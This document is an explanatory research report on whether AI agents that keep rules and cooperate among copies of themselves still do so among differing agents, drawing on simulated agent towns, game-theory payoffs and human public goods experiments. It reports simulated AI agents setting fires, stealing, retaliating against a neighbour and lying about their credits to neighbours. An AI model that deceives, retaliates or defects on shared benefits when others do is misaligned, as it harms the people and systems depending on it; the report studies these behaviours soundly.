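# Does an AI agent's good conduct survive among agents that behave differently?

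## The question and the games used to study it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, taking actions such as answering customers, writing code or making purchases. Developers mostly test agents one at a time or among copies of themselves, but agents in use increasingly deal with agents from other developers, which have different instructions and habits. It is an open question whether good conduct in the first setting predicts good conduct in the second. Good conduct here means three things that no single study measures together: following stated rules, being honest, and contributing to shared benefits even when the agent would gain by not doing so.

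*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated towns of AI agents, compares most evaluations to exams, with a bounded task, a clean environment and a score within hours. Deployed agents, by contrast, may run for months alongside others whose behaviour and origin the operator cannot control. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) notes that even researchers who put many agents together tend to give them all the same model.

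An agent that has met only its own copies has probably met very few agents that behave differently. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) sorted agents by how they cooperate and placed 92% of those running on Claude, 95% of those on Nova and all of those on Llama in the same type. Human groups, by contrast, regularly contain free riders, people who take the shared benefit and contribute nothing. In one well-known experiment, roughly 30% of people were free riders. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from a different game and nobody had given the agents varied personalities.

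Agents belonging to strangers have only begun to deal with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, found in mid-2026 that companies seldom connected agents on purpose and that public-facing agents mostly worked under tight limits. But consumers' personal agents had begun to turn up as customers. *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the two companies are working with Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others to draft an open standard for these interactions. A common standard does not show how the agents themselves work. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) starts from the difficulty that developers keep their agents' designs confidential and regulators have no right to approve them in advance.

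Tiberio Caetano, the Gradient Institute's chief scientist, warned in a statement published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources that "a collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." This can happen in two ways. A group can fail even though every agent behaves exactly as it did in its test, for instance when agents on the same model all make the same mistake at once. An agent can also behave differently because of the agents around it, and that change is the subject of this report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence on failures in deployed multi-agent systems, so most of what is known comes from simulations and games.

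### What an agent is, and how others reach it

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is the software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it, so the agent runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing. The scaffold supplies tools and extra modules, such as memory. The agent also has instructions, which the model reads before anything else and which set its role, task and limits.

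The model normally stays the same while the agent works, so other agents affect its conduct through its surroundings. They do this most directly through what it reads, such as a message or a file that both agents can edit. In a discussion, one agent's reply is the next one's input. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how groups of agents lose their diversity of opinion, notes that a small share of persistently extreme agents can shift the opinions of the rest.

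Memory makes this influence last longer. In *Emergence World*, each agent has a log of events, a diary, and a record of every other agent with labels for alliance, conflict and trust. A broken promise can therefore affect what an agent does days later, long after the agent can no longer see the original message.

Other agents can also change what an agent stands to gain without sending it a message. If three users drain a shared budget, the fourth can no longer preserve it by holding back. In the simulated towns, agents can also change each other's incentives by voting. A proposal that wins 70% of the vote can change the rules, move resources or sanction a particular agent.

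The same change in conduct can come through any of these channels, and the remedy depends on which one. An agent that stops contributing after its neighbours stop may be copying the text in its context, reacting to a recorded breach, or responding to lower returns. A filter on incoming messages would not help if the cause is lower returns.

### Homogeneous and mixed populations

A population is homogeneous if every agent runs on the same model with the same instructions, and mixed if the agents differ in model, instructions or behaviour. Authors often use these terms more loosely. For example, four of the five towns in *Emergence World* count as homogeneous because each runs on a single model, although the inhabitants have different roles, such as scientist or conflict mediator.

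Outside the laboratory, an agent from another maker will usually have both a different model and different instructions, and separating their effects takes some care. Roytburg and Ippolito simulated a social network in which each agent's instructions contained a persona, a profile and some sample posts, and they rotated the models so that the same persona ran on different models in different runs. With four models in the network, the model accounted for 31.7% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts drew, and the persona for 5.6%. Comments measure attention, not honesty or cooperation, but any study needs this rotation to attribute a difference in conduct to the model.

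Two agents with the same model and instructions can still behave differently, if only because different histories give them different memories. Experimenters can also set an agent's behaviour directly by planting agents that follow a fixed policy. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), for example, compares groups of ten with zero, one or two planted "anchor" agents. Planted co-players make the conduct of the focal agent, the one under test, easier to interpret because the experimenter knows what behaviour it faced.

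The proportions of the mixture matter too. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) tests three types of agent in groups of four: three groups of a single type, one group split two and two, and six in which one newcomer joins three residents of another type. Those six cover every pairing of newcomer and resident types, so they can be used to study how a newcomer and its group affect each other.

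### Three things a study may call good conduct

Many experiments measure how often agents cooperate in a game whose payoffs define what helps the group. Others test whether an agent keeps an explicit rule, such as a ban on deceiving customers. Still others test whether an agent keeps an opinion or a convention while the agents around it push for a different one.

Good conduct can differ from cooperating, keeping an opinion or following a convention, and can even conflict with them. Sellers' agents that jointly keep prices high are cooperating and may be breaking the law. An agent that gives up an opinion after hearing a good argument has done nothing wrong. A convention may have no moral content. In the naming game, a standard experiment on conventions, pairs of players try to pick the same name from a list.

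The evidence on whether conduct in one task predicts conduct in another is mixed. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, put twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) through several classic experiments. Bin Tareaf rates only one finding as robust, that the agents form a shared convention in the naming game. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a common pool, eight of eleven models started by contributing about as much as people do, but none finished where people finish. Models that matched people in one task, or in the first round of a task, did not reliably match them in other tasks or later rounds. The study measured similarity to people rather than good conduct, so it bears only on whether behaviour in general carries over.

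Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) come closer to a yes in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They ran 41 open-weight models through six economic games, then had teams of agents on the same models analyse data and write scientific reports under a shared budget. Models that coordinated well in the games produced better reports, and the link held after controlling for general ability. But results varied widely between games. In a game that sets everyone's payoff by the lowest effort in the group, 64% of play came near the best joint outcome, compared with 2.4% in the public goods game. A good report is also evidence of teamwork, not of whether agents would keep a rule that puts them at a disadvantage, so applying a finding about one kind of conduct to another needs a separate argument.

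### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments use a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The smallest one has two players, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among language models, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

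| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So whatever the other does, cooperating lowers a player's own score by one point and raises the other's by two. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. In single games without any added mechanism, all six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected every time.

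Repeating the game can make cooperation the higher-scoring choice. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that the partner cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects in every later round. An agent that always cooperates scores 2 a round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). An agent that always defects scores 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). The two totals are equal at δ = 1/2, and cooperation scores higher when δ is above that. An agent that cooperates over a long series of rounds may therefore be acting only to raise its own score.

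Scores from different studies are hard to compare directly. Bin Tareaf's game lasts ten rounds and gives 3 for joint cooperation and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, which keeps the order of the payoffs but increases the temptation to defect. Details that should be irrelevant can change the results. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two listed actions, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points.

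### The public goods game

With more than two players an agent can no longer answer one partner's defection without also hurting the others, which makes the public goods game the closer model of a population. In Bin Tareaf's version, four agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. An agent's payoff is

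20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

A player who contributes a token gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while the group receives 1.6 in total. Any such game is a social dilemma if a contributed token returns less than 1 to the contributor and more than 1 to the group. The game in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, played in groups of ten, also meets this condition, with returns of 0.3 and 3.

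If all four contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and pays 32 to each. If one of them keeps its 20, the pool holds 60 and pays 24 to each, so the three contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20. The full range, for agents that give all or nothing, looks like this:

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets | Group total |
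|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

In every row, an agent gains 12 tokens by switching from contributing to free riding, but a contributor's earnings depend on what the others do. With one free rider in the group, a contributor still earns more than the 20 tokens it would have if nobody contributed, but with two it earns less. A homogeneous group whose members all contribute stays in the top row, so its test scores don't show what any member would do in the lower rows, where others free ride.

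### Four views of what happens next

Suppose that one agent in a group of four contributors turns free rider. There are four views of how the other three will respond:

- Good conduct belongs to the model: training and instructions settle how an agent behaves, so the three go on contributing.
- Good conduct depends on how others behave: agents contribute more when they see or expect others to contribute, so the three cut back.
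- A whole population can tip: a few free riders change little, but past a certain share of them the rest switch together.
- Incentives and enforcement decide: the three contribute for as long as the payoffs, including any penalties for free riding, make it worth their while.

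## The view that good conduct belongs to the model

On this view, the three remaining contributors keep contributing because training has already settled how they behave. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a text, and a new free rider changes only the agent's surroundings. If training has made the disposition to contribute strong enough, the agent behaves the same way among other agents as it did among its own copies.

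Stated loosely, the view is too easy to defend, because a disposition can contain conditions. A model that steals only from thieves has a fixed disposition, but it never steals in an honest town and may steal often in a dishonest one. To be useful to a developer, the view has to be more specific. It could mean that rates are constant, so a model breaks rules equally often whatever the agents around it do. The response curve, a graph of an agent's conduct against the conduct it sees in others, would then be flat, and a developer could estimate the risk in deployment directly from a single-model test. Or it could mean that only the ranking is constant. Rates may then rise and fall with the behavior of the surrounding agents, but the model that breaks the most rules among its copies also breaks the most in a mixed population. In that case, the test would only show which model to prefer.

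### What developers ask for

AI companies' rules for their models leave little room for the influence of other agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by where they come from. Root rules rank highest. They are mostly prohibitions, they apply to every copy of the model, and neither developers nor users can override them. Instructions from OpenAI, developers and users rank next, in that order, followed by guidelines that context is enough to override. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority.

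Another agent's words usually reach the model as a tool output or quoted text. The model should treat any instructions in them as information, unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. The words also should not change how the model interprets higher rules, even if they contain a moral or logical argument. Because authority depends on the channel, a copy of the same model has no more authority than a stranger's agent on the same channel.

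When a model hands work to other agents, OpenAI requires it to hold those agents, and any agents they use, to the limits the user agreed to, including any later order to stop. OpenAI also says the model should act as if its actions have real effects even when it is probably in a simulation, because tests can only measure safety if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

There is a good argument that rules of this kind should apply however other agents behave. A ban on deceiving users makes no exception for times when others deceive, so an agent that keeps the ban only while others keep it is following a different rule. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, a player also gives up the same amount by cooperating whatever the others do. An agent that cooperates among contributors for the sake of a rule therefore has the same reason to cooperate among free riders.

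The argument is strongest for explicit prohibitions and slightly weaker for honesty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that users and developers can change only by explicit instruction, so that the mood of a conversation does not change it. Another agent's lies don't change it either, because they are not an instruction. The argument is weakest for contributing to shared benefits. Under the 2025 rules, a model may pursue only the goals that its instructions entail, and it should not act directly to benefit humanity unless told to. An agent that free rides on a common pool to save its user money may therefore break no rule.

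OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts more weight on good judgment in situations that the instructions do not address. A German trade article, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), lists new principles on social norms and a new section on human oversight that forbids a model to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. Still, good judgment takes account of the situation, including the other agents, so a model that relies on judgment has more room to respond to them than one that obeys a fixed ban.

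OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow these rules. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Suppose that every agent a model meets in training keeps the rules. "Keep the rules" and "do as the others do" then lead to the same conduct, so training cannot favour one over the other. They lead to different conduct only when some of the other agents break the rules. Reading the published rules cannot show which of the two a model has learned, so researchers need to test the same model among different groups of agents.

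### Five simulated towns

Akkil and colleagues ran such an experiment, with ten agents in each of five towns for 15 days. One town ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Grok 4.1 Fast, one on Gemini 3 Flash and one on GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four models. The researchers chose these models over the makers' strongest ones partly because of cost. All five towns had the same map, ten roles, rules and starting resources.

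The towns give agents reasons to misbehave. An agent dies when its energy runs out, and recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by pitching its achievements to the others, who vote on the awards. Agents can also ask for credits or steal them. The study defines three acts as crimes: punching another agent, stealing credits and setting fire to a building.

Every agent is told that these acts are illegal, but the wording is less firm than a root rule. The instructions describe asserting social dominance through physical contact as a way to gain influence, then add that violence is criminal. The arson tool's description reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent could take this as permission to play a villain, so the violation rates partly measure how a model interprets a role-playing prompt.

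The rates below are violations as a percentage of all actions:

| Model | Single-model town | Mixed town | Agents in the mixed town | Their violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 3 | 219 |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 2 | 3 |

In the all-Claude town, all ten agents survived and voted on 58 proposals. All ten agents in the all-Gemini town survived too, but they kept committing violations until the end. The all-Grok town died out within four days. The all-GPT-5-mini town also died out, with few violations and no votes. Its low violation rate is poor evidence of good conduct, because agents that do little break few rules. In the mixed town, three agents survived.

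### How much the model explains

In a single-model town, agents run on the same model as their neighbours, so a high violation rate could come from an agent's own model or from its neighbours' influence. The mixed town is more informative because all four models had roughly the same company there. Agents on Gemini still broke rules about a hundred times as often as agents on Claude. Gemini had the highest rate and Claude the lowest in both settings. Grok and GPT-5-mini swapped the middle two places, but their rates in the mixed town were only a tenth of a point apart.

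This is only weak evidence of a constant ranking, because it comes from four models. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, and four of those match the single-model order at least this closely, so a match this good would occur by chance one time in six.

The Claude agents' other activities fit this view. On Day 12, while fires were still breaking out around the town, an agent called Lovely published a statistical analysis of the other agents' aggression, with predictions to check later. Lovely also built a brick monument to the agents that had died, and it committed no violations in the whole run.

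Assuming that each model's rate stays constant gives much worse predictions. If Grok's single-model rate had carried over to the mixed group, its three agents would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions, but they committed 10. A developer who had tested Grok only among its own copies would have overestimated its violations in the mixed group about tenfold.

It is possible to explain this fall with a fixed disposition. Violence in the all-Grok town spread by retaliation. An agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, Anchor punched back within the minute, and threats and a theft followed in a little over an hour. Suppose that each violation provokes r further violations on average, with r below 1. Every unprovoked violation then leads to a total of

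1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r),

which is ten when r is 0.9. Among neighbours that never hit back, the same agents would commit only the unprovoked violations, a tenth as many. Their disposition would be the same in both towns, but their violation rate would not. The difficulty is that the mixed town had plenty of provocation. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of its 237 violations, so the explanation works only if they mostly left the Grok agents alone.

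The roles could also explain some of the fall. The all-Grok rate is an average over ten roles, while the mixed-town rate covers only the three that ran on Grok: a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and an intelligence specialist. Anchor, the conflict mediator, whose instructions call for "physical confrontations", counts only toward the all-Grok rate because it ran on Gemini in the mixed town. A fair comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

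Akkil and colleagues compare one role, the risk researcher Kade, across two towns. Kade's violation rate was 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok town. They conclude that the rates vary with the model, not the role. But the agents around Kade changed along with its model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the other agents.

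Agents on the same model also differed widely. Among the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of Anchor's. Anchor's low rate is surprising because its instructions were the most combative of the three. It committed three violations, which implies only about 500 actions, compared with more than 3,000 for Mira, so it may have dropped out before the town became most violent. Even so, Gemini's single-model rate of 5.3% would predict about 26 violations in 500 actions. The fall from that rate to Gemini's 4.2% average in the mixed town is small compared with the differences between agents, and hardly needs an explanation. The technology site tbreak reports an even clearer split in a Google DeepMind experiment, in which 100 agents on one Gemini model divided into cheaters and whistleblowers.

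### How much the company explains

Akkil and colleagues instead argue from these figures that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They call the resulting change normative drift. Their main example is Kade, which committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora set fire to three buildings on Day 4, and the fires became more frequent. On Day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the shared library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then used the theft tool against it twice. These three acts were the only violations by Claude agents in 8,168 actions.

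Claude's entire rise therefore comes from a single episode. One of the three acts, the threat, is not on the study's list of crimes. The rise could also be due to chance. If Kade had broken rules at its mixed-town rate all along, it would have committed 1.3 violations on average in 1,826 actions, and none about a quarter of the time. The other nine agents in the all-Claude town also had clean records, which makes chance less likely, but none of them had a neighbour that burned down buildings.

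Kade also seems unlikely to have picked up the town's norms. It acted only against the agent that had burned its home, and it did not start fires or steal from bystanders. This looks more like a standing disposition to retaliate, which the all-Claude town never triggered. Lovely ran on the same model in the same town and did not retaliate against anyone. A developer who wants rules kept unconditionally would still consider a disposition to retaliate a fault. OpenAI, for instance, forbids its models to act as enforcers of laws or morality, though that rule did not apply to Kade, which ran on an Anthropic model.

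Grok's fall is much larger than Claude's rise and gives normative drift better support. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, but they describe the Claude agents in the same town as exposed to a majority with a high violation rate. Eight of the ten agents committed only 21 of the 237 violations, so most of the neighbours were law-abiding even though the town had a lot of crime. The mixed town should have improved agents' conduct if they respond to how many of their neighbours behave well, but it could have worsened their conduct if they respond to how many bad acts they see. Unless the theory specifies which matters, it can explain a change in either direction.

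The data are also limited. The researchers ran each town several times and saw the same broad pattern, but the published numbers come from one run per town. Some of the counts conflict, with Flora's fires given as 28 in one place and 56 in another. The researchers present their observations as illustrations of what can happen, not as causal claims about the models.

### Lies in the all-Claude town

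The violation counts leave out lying, which needs no special tool. Akkil and colleagues therefore had another model screen all 70,489 actions for deception, then checked each flagged action against the records of credits, votes and other events. The all-Claude town, which had no violations, had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases. Typically an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and would shut down, when the records showed it still had some. The researchers set aside 11 more cases, in which agents spread false claims as part of announced experiments on the town.

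In the mixed town, ten of the 12 confirmed cases came from Gemini agents and none came from Claude agents. The screening model had flagged Claude agents four times, but each time the agent was truthfully offering credits for a vote, which is questionable conduct but not a lie.

A single-model test can therefore make a model look more violent or dishonest than it is in a mixed population. The models' honesty ranking also differed between the two settings. Among the single-model towns, the all-Claude town had the most confirmed lies, and the all-Gemini town had five. In the mixed town, Gemini agents told most of the lies and Claude agents told none.

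The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted a lie told to five neighbours as five cases. All 29 flagged actions in the all-Claude town, including the experiments, came from about six episodes. At that rate, two agents would produce about one episode, or perhaps two or three, since Kade was more than twice as active in the mixed town. Finding none is weak evidence that being in the mixed town made the Claude agents more honest. The counts are also minimums, because the screening model was given only the first 300 characters of each action's details and could easily miss a misleading omission. It is also a Gemini model, so it may have flagged too few actions in the all-Gemini town.

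### Separating the model from the role

In the mixed town, each role ran on only one model. Flora's instructions as resource strategist encourage it to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals", so its record could reflect those instructions, the Gemini model or both. Separating the two requires a rotation like the one Roytburg and Ippolito used in their simulated social network. Their results concern comments rather than rule-keeping, but they show what it looks like when a trait belongs to the model.

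Across 214 simulations with five open-weight models, agents running on gpt-oss-20b drew the most comments per agent in 94% of the runs that included them. Agents on Magistral-Small drew fewer than their share. The same persona drew 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small. For a given starting setup, reassigning personas among the models never reversed either effect.

The size of the effect did depend on the other agents in the network. In networks of three models, gpt-oss-20b agents drew 48% more comments from others than random mixing would produce, and in networks of four models they drew 93% more. The four-model networks also had more agents and left out one of the five models, so variety alone may not explain the increase. Still, the finding fits the idea that models keep the same ranking across networks better than the idea that they keep the same rates.

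How much the model matters compared with the persona depends on which models are compared. In networks of two models, the model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona 8.6%. When Roytburg and Ippolito excluded every run with GLM-4, the model's share fell to 2.3% and the persona's rose to 13.3%. The same could hold for conduct in the simulated towns. Gemini and Claude were so far apart there that differences between roles could hardly have hidden the gap. But Grok and GPT-5-mini were so close in the mixed town that assigning the roles differently might have reversed their order.

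The advantage of gpt-oss-20b came almost entirely from what its agents wrote. Once the analysis accounted for the length and style of the posts, knowing the model added almost nothing. A simple classifier could also identify the model behind a text 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas it had not seen in training. A model's writing style therefore persists across roles. Testing whether its good conduct does too would require the same kind of rotation in the towns, with Flora's role on Claude, Kade's on Gemini and so on, and several runs of each arrangement.

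## The view that good conduct depends on how others behave

On this view, the three remaining contributors cut back because they are conditional cooperators, players that contribute more when they see others contribute more or expect them to. Most of the detailed evidence comes from experiments on people. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter, 2007) concludes that people adapt to their group, shirking or cooperating as the others do.

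On this view, the response curve slopes upwards, which distinguishes conditional cooperation from plain generosity. In the public goods game, a contributed token has the same cost and benefit whatever the others give. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* notes that someone who gives out of altruism, or for the pleasure of giving, should therefore contribute the same amount however much the others do. A rising curve needs some other explanation, such as a sense of fairness.

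### The strategy method

A single contribution reveals little about a person's response curve. Someone who puts in 3 tokens may be a conditional cooperator who expects the others to put in about 3, or may be willing to give 3 whatever happens. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, got around this with a variant of the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every situation they might face. Their game had the same payoffs as the four-player one that Bin Tareaf later gave to language models. It went as follows:

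1. Each person read the rules and answered ten questions about the payoffs. Everyone got all ten right.
2. Each person chose an unconditional contribution, a single number from 0 to 20, without knowing what the others would do.
3. Each person filled in a contribution table. It listed the 21 possible averages of the other three members' contributions, rounded to whole tokens, and the person wrote next to each one how much they would contribute in that case.
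4. The throw of a four-sided die selected one member of each group. That member's contribution came from the table, and the other three made their unconditional contributions.

Suppose the other three contribute 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the selected member wrote 5 next to 6 and so contributes 5. The pool then holds 23 tokens and pays each player 9.2. The selected member ends with 24.2 tokens, and the player who gave 8 ends with 21.2.

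Any entry in the table could be the one that counted, so people had a reason to take each one seriously. A person who cared only about money would have written 21 zeros, since a token in the pool returns 0.4 to its owner whatever the others have done. Everyone also knew that the game would be played only once, so people whose entries rose with the others' contributions could not have been trying to build a reputation or encourage the others to give more later.

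### How people fill in the table

Fischbacher and colleagues tested 44 students in Zurich. Half were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others. Thirteen were free riders, who gave nothing no matter what the others gave. Six showed a hump-shaped pattern, roughly matching the others up to about 10 tokens and then giving less as the others gave more. Of the remaining three, one offered a single token in every case and two followed no clear pattern. Nobody offered a large amount regardless of what the others gave.

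Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 people and found similar shares:

| Type | 44 people (2001) | 140 people (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 50% | 55% |
| Free riders | 30% | 23% |
| Hump-shaped | 14% | 12% |
| Other | 7% | 10% |

A later brain-stimulation experiment, *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, found 53.6% conditional cooperators and 21.4% free riders among participants who received only sham stimulation. Studies that sort people into types in other ways have more varied results, and they do find unconditional cooperators. *One Bad Apple* (de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2009), an early draft of a study on group composition, reports that Kurzban and Houser counted 63% conditional and 13% unconditional cooperators, while Burlando and Guala counted 35% and 18%.

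Most conditional cooperators match the others only in part. In the 2001 experiment, only four people gave exactly what the others gave in every row. Conditional cooperators offered more than the others' average in just 11.9% of their entries, so most of their deviations saved them money. In the larger sample, the line that best fits the average table is

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (others' average).

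The average person gives about 1 token if the others give nothing and about 9.5 if they give all 20. These averages cover every type of person, including free riders, so they describe the population and not a typical conditional cooperator.

To test whether people followed their tables during play, Fischbacher and Gächter also had the same 140 people play ten ordinary rounds, with new groups in each round, and paid them for guessing the others' contributions correctly. People whose tables rose more steeply also tended to raise their contributions more steeply as their guesses rose, but the correlation was only 0.39. During play, people matched the others more closely than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. About half of the participants played the ten rounds before filling in the table, and their tables looked no different from those of people who filled them in first.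 The tables seem to measure a fairly stable disposition, but they predict any one person's conduct only roughly.

### Why contributions fall

In all six sessions of that experiment, contributions fell over the ten rounds. A simplified group of four players with 20 tokens each illustrates the mechanism. Suppose each of three players starts by contributing all 20 tokens, then in each later round contributes a fixed fraction m of the other three players' average contribution in the previous round. The fourth player either follows the same rule or never contributes.

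If the fourth player follows the rule and m is 1, the others' average is always 20 and so is every contribution. If the fourth is a free rider, each of the three sees two players contributing c and one contributing nothing, an average of 2c/3. Their contributions therefore shrink by a third each round. If they match only 90% of what they see, contributions shrink by a tenth each round even without a free rider, and by 40% with one. The contribution of each of the three develops like this:

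| Round | Full matching, no free rider | Full matching, one free rider | 90% matching, no free rider | 90% matching, one free rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 13.3 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 5.9 | 14.6 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.0 | 13.1 | 2.6 |

One free rider among three full matchers lowers contributions more over five rounds than a 10% shortfall in everyone's matching. Either is enough to bring contributions down towards zero eventually, even though none of the three matchers wants a group in which nobody contributes.

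The free rider's earnings fall too. Among full matchers, it earns 44 tokens in the first round but only 24.7 in the fifth. After six rounds it has earned about 186 tokens, less than the 192 it would have earned by contributing in every round. Conditional cooperation therefore gives even a selfish player a reason to contribute, if the game lasts long enough and the player anticipates the reaction. Among unconditional cooperators, the free rider would keep earning 44 tokens every round.

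Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to find out which of these causes drives the decline in real groups. Their simulated players started from the real first-round contributions, about 8 tokens on average, and updated their expectations as the real participants had, based partly on what they had just seen and partly on their earlier expectations. Players that contributed as much as they expected others to contribute stayed at about 8 tokens, so growing pessimism did not cause the decline by itself. When players followed the participants' real tables and expectations, contributions fell at close to the real rate.

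The simulated contributions also fell when every player had the same average table. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders speed up the decline but are not necessary for it. But the average table includes the zeros that free riders wrote, so the test doesn't fully remove their influence. If players use that table and expect each round to repeat the last, contributions drop from 8 tokens to 4.4, then to 2.8, and level off at 0.956/(1 − 0.425), or about 1.7. Without the 23% who were free riders, the line becomes roughly 1.24 + 0.55 × (others' average), which levels off at about 2.8. The conclusion still holds, because a group with no free riders would lose most of its cooperation if its members matched each other this incompletely.

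### Full matchers among their own copies

Four full matchers that start at 20 tokens each contribute 20 in every round, and so do four unconditional cooperators. We therefore can't tell the two groups apart by their scores, however many rounds the test lasts. When three of either kind are grouped with a free rider, each full matcher contributes 4 tokens by the fifth round, while each unconditional cooperator still contributes 20.

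Partial matchers are easier to detect, because their contributions fall even among copies of themselves. But a test has to run for several rounds and include results from the later ones, because the 90% matchers in the table above also contribute everything in a single-round test.

An accident can also reveal the difference. Suppose one of four full matchers contributes nothing for one round, perhaps because of a software error, and then goes back to matching. In the next round it contributes 20 and the other three contribute 13.3. Matching only redistributes the group's total of 60 tokens, so contributions settle at 15 each and never return to 20. Unconditional cooperators would all contribute 20 again in the round after the error, but a test without errors or lapses would not show this difference in recovery.

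Whether language models have rising response curves is something that only experiments on language models can settle.

### Changing the group

If people respond to the people around them, the same kinds of people should contribute different amounts in different groups. Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, tested this with students at the University of St. Gallen. The students first played a single round in groups of three, with a return of 0.6 per token, without knowing that the result would matter later. The researchers then ranked the students in each session by contribution and put the top three in one group, the next three in another, and so on. The students learned how the groups had been formed and what their new partners had contributed, then played ten rounds together. Other students played ten rounds in randomly formed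 groups.

Sorting raised the average contribution from 9.5 to 13.9 tokens. The top third of the sorted groups averaged 18.4, and their median contribution was still 20 in the last round, when cooperating could no longer bring any future benefit. The most cooperative third of the random groups averaged 14.1, even though the researchers selected those groups afterwards for their high contributions. The results for the middle third may be even more informative. In the sorted groups, these students had contributed only about 10 tokens in the ranking round but averaged 15 once grouped together, against 9.7 for the middle third of the random groups. Gächter and Thöni suggest that many students in the sorted middle third were willing to cooperate but had held back for fear of free riders.

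The groups of lowest contributors cooperated more than the researchers had expected. Their members had given 0.8 tokens on average in the ranking round but, judging from the other groups' averages, gave about 8 tokens a round when they played together. Their cooperation had collapsed by the final round. Gächter and Thöni suggest that these people saw that they had nobody to exploit and had to cooperate with each other to earn anything. Self-interest alone can thus make a group of free riders look fairly cooperative until the end is near. Researchers who test an AI agent among copies of itself could therefore mistake a free rider for a conditional cooperator until the last round.

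The experiment changed both who was in a group and what its members knew about each other. Sorting people without telling them seems to have an effect too. *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments* (Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe, 2007) compared random groups with groups sorted by contribution. According to de Oliveira and colleagues' draft, the participants did not know about the sorting. Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues used a person's first contribution to measure how cooperative they were. They attributed the decline in contributions in random groups to cooperative people, who gave less when they had to keep playing with free riders.

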